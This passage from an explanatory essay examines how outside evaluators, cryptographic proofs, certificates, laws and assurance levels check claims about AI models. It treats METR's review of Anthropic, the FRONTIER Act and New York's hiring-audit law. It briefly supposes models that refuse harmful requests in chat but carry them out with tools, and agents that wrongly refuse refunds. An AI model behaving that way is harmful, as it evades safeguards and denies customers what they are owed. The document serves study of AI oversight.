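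The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and four have a serious problem. If three of those four leave, the report covers seven companies, and only one of them (14%) has a serious problem, compared with 40% of the companies that joined. Readers of the real report know that four companies stayed, but can't tell whether a fifth joined and then left.

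METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with companies was one reason for the silent exit option and for its fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without telling readers. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies.

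Dropping an indefensible claim is good practice. Avoiding comparisons is harder to justify to readers, because a regulator would want to know which company supervises its agents worst. Still, METR's disclosure lets readers take these pressures into account.

### What evaluators are asking for

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). *Embedded* evaluators work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. The letter has five conditions:

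- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
- **Several points of view.** Companies embed more than one organisation and let evaluators publish their disagreements with each other and with employees.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. Companies can redact only for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
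- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and spaces as senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff one to one.

Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions probably falls under intellectual property. But Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, which is a broader category than the Forum's list.

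The time limit may be the most valuable of these conditions. An evaluator that knows the evidence will become public in two years has a strong reason to interpret it fairly now. Rivals would also gain less from old figures on computing power than from current ones. Instructions for making a weapon don't go out of date in the same way, so a fixed limit can't apply to everything.

Anthropic has moved towards some of these conditions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes'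 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions.

### Can METR be a meaningful check on Anthropic?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison and answers the title's question with "No."

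Gyges' most serious objection is that METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside. Gyges also objects to the free tokens, because tokens are the developers' main product. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funded, and Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR, but admits being unable to prove it.

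The other objections are about size and power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas banks can't remove their supervisors.

The best reply is METR's published work. It had already called some of Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May. Two months after Gyges' essay, it reported that Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold and had removed most of the best evidence from the assessment. An evaluator that only wanted to please its friends would have left out these criticisms. The November assessment also shows that a small team can answer a well-chosen question about a large company without watching everything the company does. METR can also grow, having announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. This funding answers the objection about staffing better than the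 one about who pays.

The reply doesn't address a company's power to limit what outsiders can investigate. An outside investigation of the breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents shows how tight those limits can be. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

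Gyges is therefore right that METR can't do a bank supervisor's job. METR can inform the public, but it can't force Anthropic to change anything or even to keep giving it access. Its findings can still be worth reading. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. METR could surely afford this, and readers who have to trust its judgement would know more about the interests that might affect it.

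### What cryptography and secure hardware can prove

On a few points, readers don't have to trust the evaluator. Suppose Larkspur's developer wants to prove that version 3.1 produced the 400 replies, without giving anyone the model. The developer first publishes a content hash of the model's files, and then has two main options.

Secure hardware is one way to let readers check a result when the evidence is secret. A processor with a protected area loads the model and the test program, computes a hash of each and runs the test. It then signs the hashes and the output with a key that its manufacturer built in. Engineers also call this signed record an attestation, though it involves no judgement about the product. A reader checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones. The evaluator can use the same method to hide its test questions from the developer. Readers have to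 trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

The other option is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical proof that the model with the published hash turns a given input into a given output. Anyone can check it without learning the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Such proofs take a lot of computation to produce. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proving 400 replies one after another would take up to 100 hours, and the largest models are far bigger. Model M's hacking attempts, with up to 5 million tokens each, would be much harder still to prove.

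The cheating that these methods prevent is otherwise hard to catch. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Detecting the swap depended on access to the model's internals. A cryptographic proof would rule out the swap without giving the auditor that access.

For Model M, a proof could settle some of the claims in the attestation but not others:

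| Claim | Could a proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| Build 4.2 produced these outputs | Yes |
| The scoring program counted 18 successes in 120 attempts | Yes, if the proof covers the scoring program |
| Customers receive build 4.2 | Only if the live service also proves which model it runs |
| The evaluator didn't leave out a worse run | Only with a complete record of every run |
| The evaluator tried hard enough to draw out M's abilities | No |
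| The simulated networks resemble real ones | No |

A proof can therefore be valid even when the test is useless. If Larkspur's evaluator had sent 400 requests for cake recipes, secure hardware would have confirmed just as reliably that none of the replies contained a phishing email.

These methods would not have helped METR's readers much in November, because a proof could confirm a benchmark score but not that an employee answered an interview question honestly or that METR drew the right conclusion from ambiguous data.

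### Does secrecy turn an attestation back into a seal?

Readers can partly rely on such a statement, depending on what the company hides. If an evaluator can't reveal the method or the version tested, readers can't tell whether the result applies to them, and the statement tells them little more than "Certified Safe AI" would. If only the supporting evidence is secret, they still know what the evaluator claims, how uncertain the claim is and who could change the text. They can also check the claim against later data. METR's estimate that Anthropic has about doubled the pace at which it improves its models will look wrong if later data show that the pace hardly changed. If an evaluator had written only that Anthropic's progress was "responsibly managed", no later measurement could show that the statement was wrong.

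Letting a second evaluator examine the same secrets, as the Forum proposes, would also help, especially if the two evaluators have different funders and friends. But secrets could leak from each additional evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. That risk is a reason to limit how many people see everything, but it doesn't justify hiding evidence that is merely embarrassing. Cotra warns that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

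Evaluators could make redacted reports more useful by giving two conclusions, one based on everything they saw and one based only on what readers can see. METR (2026) did something similar in May, when it said what it would probably have concluded from Anthropic's evidence alone. Readers lose little from the redactions if the two conclusions match, and otherwise they can see which part of the judgement they are taking on trust.

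## Where do laws, buyers and insurers need a yes or no?

A developer must decide whether to release an AI system, a hospital whether to buy it, and an insurer whether to accept the risk. If the system injures a patient, a court must decide whether the developer is liable. Model M's success rate of 15%, with an interval of 10% to 22%, doesn't settle any of these decisions until somebody chooses a threshold.

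If evaluators publish only their findings, every buyer has to set its own threshold. Suppose 5,000 companies consider the same system, and at each one an employee who costs $100 an hour spends ten hours on the evaluator's report. That comes to $5 million, and many of the companies will still misjudge the evidence. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an outside audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. A single verdict from a competent evaluator could therefore cost less than having every buyer judge the evidence, and would probably be more accurate.

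A threshold fixed in advance also makes it harder for a developer to argue, once the result is in, that 26% is as good as 25%. Enforcement is easier too, because an inspector can check whether a product has a certificate but would have to redo the analysis to check whether the evidence about it is "reassuring".

Insurers have less need for a yes-or-no answer than they seem to, because they can also adjust the price. Suppose two companies use AI agents to approve refunds. Each agent makes 10,000 decisions a year, and each wrong decision costs $50. One agent is wrong 1% of the time and the other 4%, so the expected losses are $5,000 and $20,000. An insurer that sees only the same mark on both has to charge each company about $12,500. The company with the more accurate agent may then go uninsured, leaving the insurer with the riskier one. If the insurer knew the error rates, it could charge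 each company based on its expected losses.

### Who should set the threshold?

An evaluator is usually the best judge of how reliable a test result is, but has no special authority over how much harm other people should tolerate. A company can decide how many wrong refunds it will accept from a model, because it pays for them. When a model might help someone make a weapon, most of the possible victims had no part in buying the model, so an elected government has a better claim to set the limit. The evaluator can then certify that a system meets the limit the company or government has set.

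The United States has one official threshold for frontier models, but it is secret. Under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, national security agencies are building classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The government asks participating developers for access to any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision.

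Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for a similar division of labour, in which the government sets the standard, the developer builds the system and a separate organisation tests it. It also compares proposals on who could stop a release. Both Anthropic and OpenAI would have outside assessors supply evidence, but Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter the deployment of a model that the assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role.

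### What today's AI marks certify

Three well-known schemes cover very different things.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | How an organisation manages its AI work | An outside certification body | How any particular model behaves |
| **CE marking under the EU AI Act** | A high-risk AI system's compliance with the Act's requirements | Often the provider itself, sometimes an outside body | The safety of the general-purpose model inside it |
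| **AIUC-1** | An AI agent and the company's controls around it | An outside auditor, with technical tests | The company's other products, and uses outside the certificate's scope |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for management systems. The auditor checks, among other things, whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks and effects of its AI, audited itself and corrected the problems it found. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if one tolerates six usable phishing emails in 400 requests and the other tolerates 60. Each certificate has a scope statement, and a buyer needs to check that it covers the relevant product. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, which is evidence about how Anthropic organises its work but isn't a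 test result for Claude.

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whether an AI system needs a CE marking depends on its use. A system that ranks job applicants or scores people for loans is normally "high-risk". Its provider must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the system must undergo a *conformity assessment* before the provider applies the marking. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, the provider does this assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an outside body, and products such as medical devices follow the procedures in their own safety laws. ISO and IEC would call a self-assessed CE marking a declaration, though many buyers probably assume that an official inspected the product.

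General-purpose models don't get a CE marking under the Act. Their developers must instead document the models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Larkspur's model would have no CE marking, and neither would an ordinary help chat built on it, but a system that used the model to score loan applicants would need one.

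AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for them. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. It comes closer to certifying behaviour than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because testers try to make the agent fail and repeat their tests at least every quarter. A certificate lasts a year.

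The link to insurance gives insurers a reason to care whether the certificate is right, since an insurer that relies on a bad one has to pay the claims. TRUSTe lacked this incentive. But the incentive applies only to losses that the policy covers, so it doesn't extend, for example, to an agent that wrongly refuses refunds to customers who never complain.

### What American laws and bills would produce

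California has the most law on outside assessment, but none of it creates a certificate for a model. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing severe risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policies, which is a good reason to ask for reports before verdicts.

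A second California law, SB 813, began as a certification scheme. In an early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies chosen by the state's Attorney General would have certified the safety of AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom backed the bill and planned to revise the kind of legal protection it offered. A later version, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have had a state commission write a minimum standard and a stricter "advanced safety" standard.

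The governor signed a much weaker text in September 2026. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*, but no developer has to hire one. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a notice that the state endorses no AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, that an audit took place under one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This wording refers to performing an audit, not passing one. A court will therefore still have to ask what the auditor found, and a detailed report would help with that far more than a mark would.

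A companion law, AB 1405, comes closest to requiring scoped attestations. From 2029, anyone who audits AI controls needed to comply with California law must register with the state. The auditor's report must include the scope, results and limitations, any important gaps in access, and a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). But the auditor has to give this report only to the audited company.

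The same law could also unintentionally turn a registration number into a safety seal. It requires auditors to display the number prominently in advertisements, but the disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement appears on the state agency's website. A customer may well see the number without seeing the disclaimer.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte's office announced it in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In September it was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill would require large developers to have an annual outside audit of whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The very largest would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate.

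The bill text from Lori Trahan's office (2026) requires the second kind of report to state its scope, period, methods and limitations. The developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary. Verifiers also give a verdict by signing an opinion on whether the developer's response to their recommendations is adequate. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, they have seven days to report it.

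If verifiers conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who alone can suspend or restrict the model. This separates judging the evidence from deciding what to do quite well. An order could apply only to certain users, uses or means of access, so even the Secretary's decision wouldn't have to be a simple yes or no.

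The routine assessments separate the two less well. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes safeguards as "acceptable" if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 15% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, for an expected loss of $15 billion. A verifier who only compares this loss with the benefits would accept the model if the benefits were worth $20 billion and reject it if they were worth $10 billion. Safety testing can't establish which figure is right, and many people would reject a 15% chance of disaster in either case. As written, the test requires a private organisation to make a political judgement, though future regulations might narrow it.

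The bill would also make licensed verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most organisations might refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity would remove one of the main reasons for verifiers to be careful, so the licensing authority would have to do more to keep them careful.

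| Law or proposal | Certificate | Report | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53**, in force | None | The developer publishes its framework and risk information | None from an audit |
| **SB 813**, from January 2027 | None for models, but the state designates verifiers | Verifiers report yearly on their standards and methods | An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit |
| **AB 1405**, from 2029 | None for models, but auditors must register | The audited company gets a signed report | None |
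| **FRONTIER Act**, proposed | None for models, but verifiers need a licence and sign opinions | The developer publishes redacted reports | Immunity for verifiers |

Other states are trying different versions. The Illinois legislature passed a bill that requires outside audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, and a New York bill would accredit organisations to check developers' compliance with their own frameworks. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* orders a study of verification organisations, due in November 2026. Connecticut is the exception to the pattern in the table. Companies in its voluntary pilot would earn a "trusted market signal", Fathom reports, and that sounds much more like a seal. Fathom has an interest in how these schemes turn out, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of the California bill. The FRONTIER Act would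 override much of this by barring states from imposing their own duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reports.

None of these schemes can issue a meaningful certificate without detailed criteria. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes one attempt to write them. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, plans to turn international standards into specifications that outside assessors can check. OpenAI's engineers know a lot about what can be tested, but OpenAI would benefit from criteria that its own models already meet, so somebody else should decide whether the criteria are strict enough.

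### Four levels instead of pass or fail

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) as a middle option between a yes-or-no verdict and an ungraded report. The levels grade how much confidence an audit can support, and extend the distinction accountants make between limited and reasonable assurance.

| Level | Length of the audit | Basis for the conclusion | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
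|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of several model versions, and largely the company's word | In three weeks, auditors found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| **AAL-2, moderate** | Several months or more | Internal documents, interviews and repeats of some company tests | The company followed its release rules for this deployment | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
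| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception |
| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Secure hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, but the top two levels still needed research. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the top levels several million dollars a year.

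Besides the level, the audit report they propose would include the scope and any exclusions, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning behind each conclusion, and recommendations. Boards, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a standard summary of the scope, level and conclusions. If the company wrote its own summary, the auditor would confirm that it was fair. The FRONTIER Act would leave the public summary to the developer, so it could usefully include the same check.

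Companies could easily turn a level into a seal. AAL-2 grades the audit, but "Audited to AAL-2" sounds like a grade for safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. But Brundage and colleagues expect companies to work with their auditors and fix problems before publication, so most of the levels that customers see would accompany favorable conclusions. This would strengthen the impression that a higher level means a safer company. Microsoft's advertising of Windows 2000's EAL4 certificate shows how readily a seller will quote a level without its conclusion.

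An auditor could reduce the problem by forbidding companies to quote the level alone. "AAL-1: no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks in three weeks of testing" fits on one line, is much harder to misuse, and lets readers see what the grade refers to without opening the report.

Some contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could sell or perform such audits, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the company behind AIUC-1, so their claims about how much auditing the world needs deserve scrutiny. But the levels mostly draw attention to what cheaper audits can't detect, which a seller would not normally emphasise.

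### When a narrow audit misses the risk

Brundage and colleagues also make a strong argument against narrow audits. An auditor can be right about one component and still mislead readers about the company's overall risk. They call this an *abstraction error*. Every sentence of a scoped attestation about Larkspur could be true and readers could still be misled. The auditor might test the public version while employees use an internal version with fewer safeguards. The developer might change a filter the following week. Larkspur might refuse dangerous requests in a chat but carry them out when another company connects it to a set of tools. Or its public interface might be secure while the computers that store the model are easy to break into.

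New York City has tried a narrow audit on a large scale. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The audit mainly measures *impact ratios*, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men (50%) and 90 of 300 women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 50%, or 0.6. The auditor calculates such ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

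These figures are useful, but they leave out a lot. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and it doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that selected applicants by tossing a coin would have impact ratios close to 1. The law also sets no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has to publish it but can keep using the tool under this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

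For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that vague definitions had let auditors, vendors and employers shape the law in practice.

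The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also placed test calls to the city's complaints line, which misdirected 75% of them.

A "Certified Fair" seal would have failed for some of the same reasons, since employers could also have decided that they didn't need one. But the missing pass mark did matter, because the law required a number and made nobody responsible for acting on it. A city could have kept the detailed results and also set a ratio below which an employer must justify the tool or stop using it.

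### Following a procedure and achieving a safe outcome

An outside reviewer can also give a clear yes or no to the wrong question. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. Under the policy, the review would focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". METR, by contrast, reviews Anthropic's risk reports to assess whether the company's conclusions about risk are right.

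Suppose a policy requires a developer to test each model for hacking ability and have an executive sign the results before release. A procedural reviewer can confirm that both steps happened even if the model broke into every simulated network. The review is still useful because a company that skips its own tests is unlikely to notice a dangerous model. It is also unusually easy to do well, because questions such as whether the executive signed have yes-or-no answers.

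The FRONTIER Act would require the broader assessment only of companies that have more than $5 billion in revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development. A smaller developer could pass its annual audit by following its own safety framework, even if that framework is weak. Customers who learn that a developer "complied with its safety framework" should therefore find out what the framework allows.
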